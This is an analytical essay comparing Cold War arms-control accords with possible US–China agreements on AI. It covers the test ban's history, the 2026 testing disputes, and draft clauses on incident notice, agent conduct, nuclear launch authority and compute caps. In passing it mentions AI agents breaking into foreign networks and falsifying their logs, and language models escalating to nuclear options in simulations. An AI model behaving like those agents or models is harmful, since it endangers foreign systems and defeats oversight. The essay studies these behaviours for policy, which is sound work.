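Fallout had frightened the public for almost a decade before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, but that fear had not produced a complete ban. Even when the pressure was strongest, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. The treaty did not start American underground testing, since the United States carried out 100 such tests in 1962 and 1963. In the early 1980s, very large crowds demonstrated for a nuclear freeze, although neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere for about twenty years.

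The dispute depends on whether a complete ban was achievable soon after 1963, and there is little sign that it was. The critics are probably right that the treaty made continued testing easier to tolerate, but that would have mattered most if governments had been close to agreeing on more. Supporters can say that the treaty kept a complete ban on the agenda, but they cannot show that it brought one about.

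### The comprehensive ban in 2026

The CTBT will enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) lists the nine that have not. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, while India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it would not test unless the United States did.

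Countries have nevertheless almost stopped testing nuclear weapons. They have carried out fewer than 12 known tests in the past three decades, compared with more than 2,000 before that. The latest was North Korea's, in September 2017. Lendon (2026) reports in *Good news* that in January the world passed its longest period without a nuclear explosion since 1945.

It is uncertain how much of this restraint the treaty caused. Losey (2025, *Experts*) consulted experts who warned that if the United States resumed testing, other countries would follow and catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has carried out 1,030 tests and China 45. If those experts are right, a complete ban limits China more than the United States, and Washington would have reason to maintain it even without a treaty.

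President Trump has put this restraint in doubt. In October 2025 he directed the "Department of War" to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy tests nuclear weapons, not that department, and does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Some listeners thought Trump meant testing missiles. Later statements by the Vice President and the Secretary of Defense did not clarify what he meant. On 5 November Vladimir Putin told the Russian military to begin preparing for tests.

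In February 2026 the State Department accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. It said China had used decoupling, which means muffling a bomb by exploding it in a large cavity (Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*). This method had worried American negotiators in 1959. Robert Floyd, the head of the organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring system, answered that the system had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day, but added that it can detect only explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

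Christopher Yeaw, a senior State Department official, said instruments in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event and that there was "very little possibility" it was anything but an explosion. China called the charge "outright lies". Satellite images reviewed by a Washington think tank showed no unusual activity at the Chinese test site. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the available seismic data are inconclusive.

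The treaty would allow short-notice inspections of the site once it is in force, but the United States, China and Russia are helping to prevent that by not ratifying it. The lack of inspections is therefore contributing to the dispute, as it did in 1963. Some technical work continues. In September the NNSA, the agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA 2026).

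Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reports that Yeaw dismissed the CTBT as "a fig leaf" and confirmed that the United States intended to test on an "equal basis". But Yeaw also said that this did not mean returning to multi-megaton atmospheric tests. Even an official who wanted to end the wider moratorium did not challenge the 1963 ban. He may respect it, or atmospheric tests may have lost their military value.

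No known test has followed. In an interview on 15 November 2026, the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov said it would be "too optimistic" to rule out a return to testing, and that Russia would respond if another power tested first (relayed by Panamericana in *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*).

### What a shallow AI accord could do

The US–China incident channel does not require either government to build less AI. How much it changes their behavior will depend on whether they send each other warnings they would otherwise have withheld. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often one government reported an incident before the other found out about it, not just that the channel is open.

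A shallow AI accord could still remove one harm, as the test ban did with fallout, while the rivalry went on. For example, two governments might agree to make developers contain their AI agents, so that fewer agents broke into foreign companies and public services. Potential victims would benefit even if both countries trained more powerful models every year.

Such an accord might also weaken public demand for anything stronger. The break-in at Hugging Face showed people what a loss of control could look like. If such incidents stopped, voters might pay less attention to dangers they cannot see, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The history of the test ban shows this could happen, though it doesn't show that refusing a limited accord would produce a better one.

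A cap on training compute could restrict the parties very little at first and much more later. If they set it above the largest run anyone was planning, they would initially give up nothing. Within a few years their companies might want to exceed it, and the government with the stronger industry would have the most reason to leave, as the United States left the ABM Treaty. Years of perfect compliance before companies wanted larger runs would be poor evidence that the cap could survive.

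Downs and colleagues would expect a cap to need a penalty if it really held companies back. For oil tankers, the penalty was detention in port. For AI, it might be losing access to advanced chips, but the United States already restricts sales of these chips to China, so it has less left to threaten China with.

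## Whether narrow scope is what brought rivals in

People who recommend the Cold War accords as models for AI usually rely on an argument about causes:

1. The United States and the Soviet Union refused broad plans.
2. They accepted narrow ones.
3. The difference in scope explains why they answered differently.
4. A narrow proposal will therefore bring rivals in again.

The argument that narrow scope brought rivals in fits well with the four accords and the failed plans before them. It fits much less well once we include broad agreements that succeeded, narrow talks that failed, and the years when Moscow refused the test ban it eventually signed in 1963.

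### Broad or intrusive agreements that rivals signed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires almost every country that joins to give up nuclear weapons for good and to let international inspectors check its civilian nuclear plants. The superpowers, which kept their own arsenals, promoted it together because, as Cameron explains, each feared that new nuclear states would resist its influence and might drag it into a regional war. They also left out a dispute over the United States training allied crews to deliver American nuclear weapons in wartime. In late 1966 the Soviet Union stopped asking for wording that would forbid this. India, Pakistan, Israel, Brazil and South Africa refused to sign, and France and China stayed out for decades.

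The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) covered only one class of weapon, but it was far more intrusive than any of the four accords. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and admitted each other's inspectors to bases and factories. In 1981 President Reagan had proposed eliminating such missiles, and Moscow had refused. In October 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, would agree only as part of a package that also restricted American work on missile defence in space. He dropped that condition in February 1987, and the two leaders signed the treaty in December.

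The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans a whole class of weapons, from development to use, and sends inspectors into private chemical plants. By then the superpowers had large, ageing stocks they no longer much wanted, and Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s had shown what would happen if the weapons spread. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) points out that gas still has military value, since even the threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks. Most governments still decided that the suffering and the risk of retaliation outweighed that value. By 2023 the parties had destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, although Syria used gas after joining.

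All three treaties demanded more than the four accords did. Governments signed the treaties because they feared a weapon would spread or thought they would be safer if neither side had it.

The INF Treaty also shows a drawback of having few parties. In a 2021 brief for CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, the former Pentagon official Eric Edelman describes how Russia came to resent a ban that bound only two countries while China, Pakistan and Iran built the kinds of missiles it prohibited. Moscow and Washington invited other states to join in 2007, but none agreed. Russia then developed a forbidden missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

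### Narrow talks that failed or achieved little

In 1977 and 1978, American and Soviet delegations held four rounds of talks on limiting their forces in the Indian Ocean. The talks concerned one region, and each side could count the other's warships on its own. The Soviet delegation opened with demands it knew were extreme, according to an American report in the State Department's published records. The Soviets wanted the United States to dismantle its bases, keep out aircraft carriers, missile submarines and strategic bombers, and accept deeper cuts because American allies also had forces in the region.

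American officials disagreed about what they wanted. President Carter thought that Diego Garcia, the island where the United States was building a base, had little strategic importance. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* shows that the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected even to the word "freeze". They preferred a limit on the yearly average of ship-days, where one ship-day is one ship present for one day, which would still let them gather a fleet in a crisis. A limit of 3,650 ship-days would allow ten ships all year or forty ships for three months. A rival who saw forty ships arrive would not know until the end of the year whether the agreement still held.

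The geographical boundary also left open what to count. Warnke, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, reported that the Soviets still wanted to take allied forces and bases in neighbouring areas into account. His Soviet counterpart privately asked Warnke whether he could check that the French planned no big build-up. The Soviets also objected to the United States finishing its construction on Diego Garcia.

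The wider rivalry then disrupted the talks. By January 1978 the Soviet Union was helping Ethiopia fight Somalia in the Horn of Africa, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to postpone the next round. Brzezinski (1978), in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, advised Carter to go ahead but to have Warnke deliver a "stiff message" about the Horn. The round took place in February and was the last. When Moscow asked about resuming in July 1979, American officials cited the Horn, Iran and Afghanistan as reasons to wait, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Policy Review Committee Meeting* (1979).

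The anti-satellite talks of 1978 and 1979 got further, and by the third round the delegations were working on a joint draft. *ASAT Arms Control*, a 1985 history by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, names the two countries' unequal programmes as a substantial obstacle. The Soviet Union had a weapon that the Americans considered ready for use, while the United States had a potentially better one that it had not yet tested. A short pause in testing would have suited the United States, which could continue its research on the ground, but a permanent ban might have left it behind the Soviet Union.

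The two sides also disagreed about what to forbid. The Soviet draft let a party attack a satellite if that party said it was the target of a "hostile act". Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Soviet ambassador in May 1979 that this would make the agreement "hollow", according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State*. Vance offered consultations and a right to withdraw instead. New Paradigms Forum's *Arms Control in Outer Space* adds that Moscow insisted on covering the American Space Shuttle while secretly developing a shuttle of its own. The third round ended in June 1979 so that both sides could consult at home. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, relations collapsed, and the talks never resumed.

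The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in 1973. Brezhnev had wanted the two countries to promise never to use nuclear weapons against each other, which would have undercut the American promise to defend Western Europe with them. Nixon's negotiators reduced this to a general duty to avoid dangerous confrontations and to consult urgently if nuclear war seemed possible. Four months later, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Soviet leaders had learned of the plan a few days earlier and did not consult the United States. When Brezhnev then threatened to send troops, the United States raised the alert level of its forces without consulting the Soviet Union. The agreement had a single purpose, but it described an outcome to avoid without listing specific acts that would violate it.

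### Why Khrushchev said yes in 1963

The test ban's history is the biggest problem for the argument that narrow scope brought rivals in. Burr and Montford (2003) note in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* that Khrushchev refused to consider a partial ban until the late spring of 1963. The draft he rejected in August 1962 had the same scope as the final treaty, so scope cannot explain why his answer changed.

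The Cuban missile crisis came between the two answers and made both governments eager to reduce tension. But Khrushchev first moved towards the broader treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* describes his letter of 19 December 1962, in which he gave up his absolute opposition to inspections. He kept refusing the partial ban for about five more months, so the crisis may have made him want an agreement, but not specifically a narrow one.

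The end of the Soviet test series fits the dates better. The Soviet Union was in the middle of a series when Khrushchev refused offers in September 1961 and August 1962. Burr and Montford report that his military had pressed him to break the earlier moratorium, and by the end of 1962 the military had the results of well over a hundred new tests. However, nobody was testing when he refused the first offer in April 1959, and in the summer of 1963 the Americans expected him to start another series soon.

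China gave Khrushchev a reason to want this particular treaty. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman told Washington on 18 July that Khrushchev's main concern was his struggle with Beijing for leadership of the communist movement. The Soviet journalist Zhukov had told Harriman that if "all 130 countries" joined the ban, poorer nations, especially in Africa, would put great pressure on China. Harriman still considered the theory "too nebulous" to guide his tactics. That September, State Department analysts concluded that Soviet leaders clearly opposed a Chinese bomb (Hughes, 1963, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*). But they relied on what the two communist governments said about each other after the treaty was finished. The quarrel was also several years old, since Moscow had stopped helping the Chinese bomb programme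 in 1959.

Satellite reconnaissance explains little about the timing of the partial test ban. By the autumn of 1961, American photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Washington had feared, but Khrushchev refused the partial ban again almost a year later. Governments could detect atmospheric tests without satellites, which mattered more for the missile agreements of the 1970s.

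Both leaders had domestic reasons to settle. Khrushchev began the Moscow talks by telling Harriman that military spending was a burden on ordinary people. The test ban would save little money by itself, but better relations might let him spend less on arms. Democrats such as Senator Hubert Humphrey were pressing Kennedy for a ban. Kennedy's speech of 10 June also seems to have helped. About four days later, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, Khrushchev mentioned a possible partial ban to the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak. Khrushchev later told Harriman that no president since Roosevelt had made a better statement.

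Cameron sees an unwritten bargain over Germany behind the treaty. If he is right, the superpowers accepted a narrow text partly because it stood for a broad political bargain, and a narrow text without one might have failed again.

Still, narrowing helped once both sides wanted a deal. In April 1963 Khrushchev's government accepted the hotline, which it had previously tied to general disarmament. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev refused a comprehensive ban with inspections and accepted a partial one that same afternoon. Gorbachev did much the same when he separated the INF missiles from missile defence. In all three cases a leader or government rejected a package and then accepted part of it, with little time for anything else to change. These cases are the best evidence that narrow scope brought rivals in, but they support only the claim that removing a disputed part can help when governments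 already want an agreement and that part is the obstacle.

### Comparing the cases

In the table, "own means" means that each side could check compliance without the other's help. A "professional channel" exists if specialists dealt with each other directly under the agreement. A "recent crisis" is a serious shock within about two years of the deal. "Third parties" refers to a shared worry about what other countries might do.

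| Case | Clear line | Own means | No valued programme given up | Professional channel | Recent crisis | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concluded and largely kept for years** | | | | | | |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outer Space Treaty's weapons clause, 1967 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
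| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| **Failed or achieved little** | | | | | | |
| Prevention of Nuclear War agreement, 1973 | No | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
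| Indian Ocean talks, 1977–78 | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Anti-satellite talks, 1978–79 | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |

A clear line is the only feature that appears, at least partly, in every success and in none of the failures. CNAS, which also studied successes and failures, similarly concluded that simple limits work best. It summarises research by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who found that a weapons ban is more likely to be effective if it is narrow and clear about what it permits. But Crootof and another scholar, Sean Watts, give more weight to how useful the weapon is, and CNAS agrees that military value matters most in whether states want arms control.

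The evidence for clear lines is weaker than the table suggests, because a clear line may result from governments wanting an agreement, which gives them a reason to solve drafting problems. The Soviet exception for "hostile acts" could have been a drafting problem or a way to keep the right to attack satellites.

Rivals can also reject a proposal whose limits are clear. In 1981 the Soviet Union proposed a ban on placing weapons of any kind in orbit, which, according to *ASAT Arms Control*, would have let both countries keep the anti-satellite weapons they had. The Reagan administration refused to negotiate on the draft, which would also have prevented missile defences in space. In 1984 Moscow asked for talks on space weapons alone, while Washington wanted to discuss nuclear missiles as well, and they failed to agree on an agenda that summer. Each side preferred the scope that suited it, so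 a proposal to discuss only one subject can look to the other side like an attempt to protect everything else from negotiation.

Outside monitoring doesn't distinguish the successes from the failures. Talks on the Indian Ocean failed even though warships there were easy to see, while rivals agreed to the INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which needed inspectors. Outside monitoring helps when governments refuse inspections, but by the late 1980s Moscow no longer refused them.

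All three failures lacked a professional channel, but such channels usually begin after governments sign. A channel can help explain why the Incidents at Sea Agreement lasted, but not why the two governments concluded it. Shared concern about other countries helped with the test ban, the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, though four other agreements succeeded without it. A recent crisis was more common among the successes, but the INF Treaty succeeded without one.

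An agreement is easier to sign when the parties give up nothing of value, as the 1973 text shows, but that does little to make it useful. The INF Treaty, by contrast, required both sides to destroy new and expensive missiles.

### What ten chosen cases can show

A few cases can disprove a universal rule. The anti-satellite talks show that narrow scope does not always bring rivals in, and the Chemical Weapons Convention shows that broad agreements do not always fail. But ten cases are too few to estimate how much each feature contributed, because six features that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and most of those combinations have no example.

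If a feature had nothing to do with success and happened to be missing in three of the ten cases, the chance that those three would be exactly the failures would be 1 in 120. That is strong evidence for the clear line only if the person scoring the cases didn't know how they ended. Somebody who remembers the argument over fractional orbits could mark the space clause as only partly clear. The cases are also not independent, since the Indian Ocean and anti-satellite talks both suffered from the decline in relations at the end of the 1970s.

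Choosing precedents because they succeeded causes a more basic problem, which statisticians call selection bias. Let *s* be the share of all narrow proposals that succeed. If we picked *n* of them without looking at the results, the chance that all of them had succeeded would be

$$P(\text{all succeed}) = s^{\,n}$$

If each narrow proposal independently succeeds with probability *s*, the chance that four proposals all succeed is about 66 percent if *s* is 0.9 and only 1 in 10,000 if *s* is 0.1. Four successes would therefore be strong evidence that narrow proposals usually work, provided we picked the proposals without regard to their outcomes. If we picked them because they succeeded, the chance of seeing four successes is 100 percent whatever *s* is, and we learn nothing about *s*. Adding three failures picked because they failed lets us look for differences between the two groups, but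 the share of successes in the sample still doesn't estimate *s*.

To estimate how often rivals accept narrow proposals, a historian would need a list of proposals compiled before anyone knew their outcomes, including those that were never negotiated. The American paper of December 1962 on accidental war is a very small list of this kind. It offered several separate narrow measures, and the Soviet Union accepted only the direct line between Washington and Moscow.

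## How far the precedents fit a catastrophe-only AI agreement

A catastrophe-only AI agreement could borrow from all four accords at once. Suppose the United States and China were negotiating one with these clauses:

1. Each government tells the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system run from its territory has entered computers in the other country without permission, or has caused serious damage there.
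2. No AI agent run from either country may alter data or interrupt a service on the other's power, hospital or nuclear command networks, or falsify the logs of what it did there.
3. Only a human being may decide to use a nuclear weapon.
4. Each government announces, 30 days in advance, any training run on its territory that will use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The notice clause follows the Hotline Agreement and the duty to report accidents, which the superpowers added in 1971. Like the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the conduct clause allows surveillance and forbids only dangerous behaviour. The nuclear clause resembles the weapons clause of the Outer Space Treaty, because each side would renounce something it has no known plan to do. The training clause, like the Limited Test Ban Treaty, covers only the most visible part of an activity, so it leaves out smaller training runs and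 the purpose of the model.

### Rating the four clauses

The table rates the clauses on the same six features as the historical cases.

| Clause | Clear line | Own means | No valued programme given up | Professional channel | Recent crisis | Third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Conduct of AI agents | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No |
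| Human decision over nuclear use | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Announcement of training runs | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The notice clause covers an intrusion but not a stolen model, and it covers a crash only if someone decides that the damage was serious, so its scope is partly clear. A government can find an intruder on its own networks, but it can't tell whether a warning came late because it can't see when the other government learned of the intrusion. The clause doesn't require either side to give up a programme. The existing AI dialogue provides part of a professional channel for notices, though finance and trade officials run it.

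The clause would also work for only some incidents. In comments to VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government might report an accident but won't report its own attack.

**Conduct.** Interrupting a hospital's computers is a fairly clear violation. But the clause permits spying, and an agent that only reads a power company's files may be preparing an attack, so the line is again only partly clear. The victim can see the damage without the other side's help but may need weeks to learn who caused it. The clause is rated only "partly" for giving up nothing of value because armed forces that want to be able to shut down a rival's power grid in a war would have to keep their AI agents from doing so. The two countries have no annual meeting, like the one between the American and Soviet navies, where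 specialists could review complaints.

**Nuclear use.** The line is clear at the moment of launch but much less clear before it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy for connecting its command systems, in which AI would organise and analyse incoming information. One of its five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same system. A president could then make the launch decision personally, as the clause requires, but base it on a warning that AI had put together.

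AI may be dangerous even if humans keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz report simulations in which five older language models played national leaders. All five escalated at first, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Such simulations can't show how an officer would use a model's advice, but they are a reason to be concerned about the advice as well as the launch decision.

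In 2024 the American and Chinese leaders promised to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Neither government could check from outside whether the other was keeping the promise, and it required neither to give up anything it is known to want. The leaders made the promise themselves and set up no standing group of officers to follow it up, so the two sides have no professional channel for working on it.

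Even with a numerical threshold for announcing training runs, the parties would have to agree on how to count a run that a company splits in two or continues later. Satellites can't show what a data centre is calculating, so neither side could check the other's announcements by its own means. Companies would lose some secrecy about their plans but wouldn't have to cancel any runs. Chinese and American specialists do not meet to compare training runs.

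The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved the behaviour that the notice and conduct clauses cover. It counts only partly as a recent crisis because it didn't set Washington against Beijing. No comparable shock is known to have involved AI in nuclear command or an unannounced training run. Only the training clause fits the precedents at all in addressing a shared worry about third parties. Both governments have reason to worry about who else might build the most powerful models, but no country today plays the part that China played in 1963. The other three clauses mainly concern what the United States and China might do to each other.

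No clause scores higher than its precedent on any feature, and the training clause falls furthest short. The test ban was helped by detection from outside, a recent crisis and a shared worry about China.

### Turning the announcement into a limit

The first four clauses would leave every laboratory free to train whatever it liked. Under the fourth, a company would have to announce a training run but could start it 30 days later. To slow the development of dangerous models, the two governments would have to turn the announcement requirement into a cap on training runs, and each would want to know that the other was complying.

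Monitoring from outside would not be enough to verify a catastrophe-only AI agreement. Figures in the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues imply that 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their top speed, could complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 117 days. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a data centre of that size but are unsure about one with 1,000 chips. Ten of these smaller sites might do the same work if their owner could link them well enough.

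Their draft therefore relies on on-site inspection. It bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the number in the example. Before any run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the laboratory must let the agreement's technical staff examine all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing, and either can refuse. The inspectors may not carry away data or storage devices. Even so, a Chinese official could stop an American company's work, and the review would expose its methods. In 1963 Khrushchev rejected a less intrusive arrangement, three short visits a year to places where tremors had occurred.

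The main problem with using the Cold War accords as precedents is that the clauses of an AI agreement that most resemble them would not restrain AI development. A clause that did restrain it would need the kind of inspection that the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on. They did accept inspectors in the INF Treaty of 1987, but by then both had decided that they would be safer without the missiles. Neither the United States nor China thinks it would be safer without its best AI models.

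### Private companies build the systems

The American and Soviet governments owned the bombs and warships that the four accords covered. Fujimoto and Benz discuss a warning from Henry Kissinger and the political scientist Graham Allison that private companies drive AI development and may give too little weight to national interests. In all but the nuclear clause of the four, a government that signed would be promising how other people will behave.

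Governments have kept international promises about the conduct of private companies by passing domestic laws. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 act through which Congress applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies, and the changes to the Clean Air Act that banned chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Congress could likewise require AI developers to report incidents and contain their agents.

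These precedents support the notice and conduct clauses better than a cap on training. A chemical company could comply with the convention and still sell nearly everything it made, but a training cap would stop an AI company from building the next version of its main product. The draft would also gather privately owned chips into monitored facilities, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government might have to use its power to take private property and pay the owners. The companies would therefore have strong reasons to lobby against the law.

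Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax a limit, whether or not the danger had passed. If the parties agreed to raise the limit after a year without serious incidents, a company might hide its incidents, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one.

### The same chips do permitted and forbidden work

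An atmospheric nuclear test cannot be mistaken for civilian activity, but an AI chip can be used to run a customer-service program and train a dangerous model on the same day, and the two uses look the same from outside.

Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted lookalike by measuring neutrons. Trained experts on either side could check the reading against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz think AI has nothing comparable. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside a model, but their methods can't yet provide evidence that the whole field would accept about whether the model is dangerous.

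Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would have countries separate their AI hardware before it is inspected. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, barred the parties from keeping intercontinental missiles at space launch sites. The draft would similarly require countries to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities within 120 days, and to keep AI chips apart from other computers where they can.

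That would make the chips easier to count, but it would not show whether they were being used for training or ordinary use, because the same chips do both. To tell the two apart, Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuing physical access. They hope chips will eventually be able to report their own use securely, and expect this to take another two to five years to develop.

The notice and conduct clauses largely avoid this problem. They apply to what a system has done, so nobody needs to know what else its chips were used for.

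### A lead may be worth more than mutual restraint

Neither superpower expected to win the Cold War by testing bombs in the atmosphere, but many people in Washington and Beijing expect AI to decide which country is stronger. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, told CNBC on 20 November that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times. That week the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury, Bessent's department, wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

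A simple comparison shows what it would take for a government to prefer a limit. Let *q* be its estimate of its chance of winning the race and *V* the value of winning, and suppose that the loser loses the same amount. Let *H* be the harm that an AI catastrophe would do to the country and *r* the amount by which a limit would lower the chance of one. The government prefers the limit if

$$rH > (2q-1)V$$

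With invented values of 100 for *V* and 1,000 for *H*, a government that gives itself a 70 percent chance of winning would sign if the limit lowered the risk of catastrophe by more than 4 percentage points. If *V* were also 1,000, the limit would have to lower the risk by more than 40 points. A rival that accepted the same odds would expect to lose the race, so it would want the limit even if it thought there was no danger.

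A limit is harder to agree on when both sides expect to win the race. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If each side puts its chance of winning at 70 percent, both need to be persuaded to accept a limit. A model by Stafford and colleagues, summarised in Hatz's 2025 review of the nuclear analogy, suggests that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, so a limit would also be more valuable in such a race.

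Advocates of restraint answer that a catastrophe would also harm the winner. In the formula, a large enough *H* outweighs any lead if the government believes *r* is above zero. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both saw that stopping the spread of the bomb was in their interest. They think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding.

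Finke assumes that the parties would fear AI as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and quotes Kennedy's reported estimate that the Cuban missile crisis had at least a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. There are only faint signs of that fear in Washington. When Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi on 20 November, he said of super intelligence, "Problem is, it may be too super." He gave no details of the guardrails, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

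A lead may also be worth less than it seems if it doesn't last. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, notes that Soviet spies got through the security around the Manhattan Project. He expects the main ideas behind powerful AI to leak in the same way, which would leave the leader little time to spend on safety.

Confidence in an AI lead makes some of the four clauses easier to accept than others. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Trump's belief in the American lead makes him freer to approve talks. Chan also called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A leader who feels safely ahead can agree to the notice clause with little risk, but has less reason to accept a cap.

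### The technology changes faster than treaties

The 1963 nuclear test ban has needed no revision because what counts as an explosion in the air has not changed. A compute limit would become less restrictive every year, and Fujimoto and Benz add that the technology may have advanced before negotiators finish.

An agreement can partly keep up with technical progress by letting somebody revise its computing limit quickly. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the limit at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. The limit can't be lowered forever, because Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, so ordinary computers would eventually be enough. Their draft therefore also bans research that makes training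 more efficient. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. An agreement with such a ban is no longer narrow in any useful sense, because it regulates what scientists may study.

Finke looks at how governments handled the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, they promised only to study the problem, and they agreed on binding limits later. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that order and reverses it. The parties would set limits first and then work out when to lift them.

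A limit on what a system can do would not loosen in this way. Finke mentions a ban on systems that can copy themselves without human help. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit abilities, but nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. The notice, conduct and nuclear clauses avoid most of the problem because they describe acts and their effects, which a new training method doesn't change.

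### An accident may start in a third country

In 1963 only four countries had tested a nuclear weapon, and three of them negotiated the test ban. An AI accident, however, can start wherever someone has a capable enough model. Scher and colleagues say that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations by mid-2025. They expect many of these to be available for anyone to download, and think it is too late to stop people from using them.

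One more sentence could fix the notice clause, by having each government promise to pass on what it learns about a dangerous system in a third country. A cap is harder to fix, because it would hold back its two parties while others caught up. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China halted without worldwide enforcement, the halt would probably last only a couple of years before another country overtook them.

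They answer that most countries would follow if Washington and Beijing led, and that the coalition could withhold chips from the rest. This is plausible for new chips but does little about those already sold. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, shows how a government can take part without signing. It is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspection of its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the inspectors. According to Hatz, Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn that a club of advanced countries could deepen the divide between countries that have the technology and those that don't, a complaint also made about the nuclear treaty.

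On 20 November, Trump said that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, KJZZ reports. His reasons may be unrelated to arms control, but if this became policy, more of those companies' computing would stay within reach of an agreement between two countries.

Finke accepts that some countries may stay out and would let a party leave on four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so the parties could start training again before that country finished building. But if each party could judge for itself whether events justified leaving, as in the 1963 treaty, a party that simply no longer wanted the limit could leave just as fast.

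### Where the proposals disagree

Finke and Scher et al. both start from a cap on training compute but disagree about how it should end. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Scher et al. want the restrictions to stay until AI is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which might take decades. They accept that five years of restrictions could reduce the risk substantially but doubt that this would be enough.

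The difference matters most when the parties fall out. Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to race again could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. In the other draft, Washington and Beijing must both accept any change of policy, so either could keep the cap in place. The option of letting the agreement expire makes Finke's version easier both to sign and to leave.

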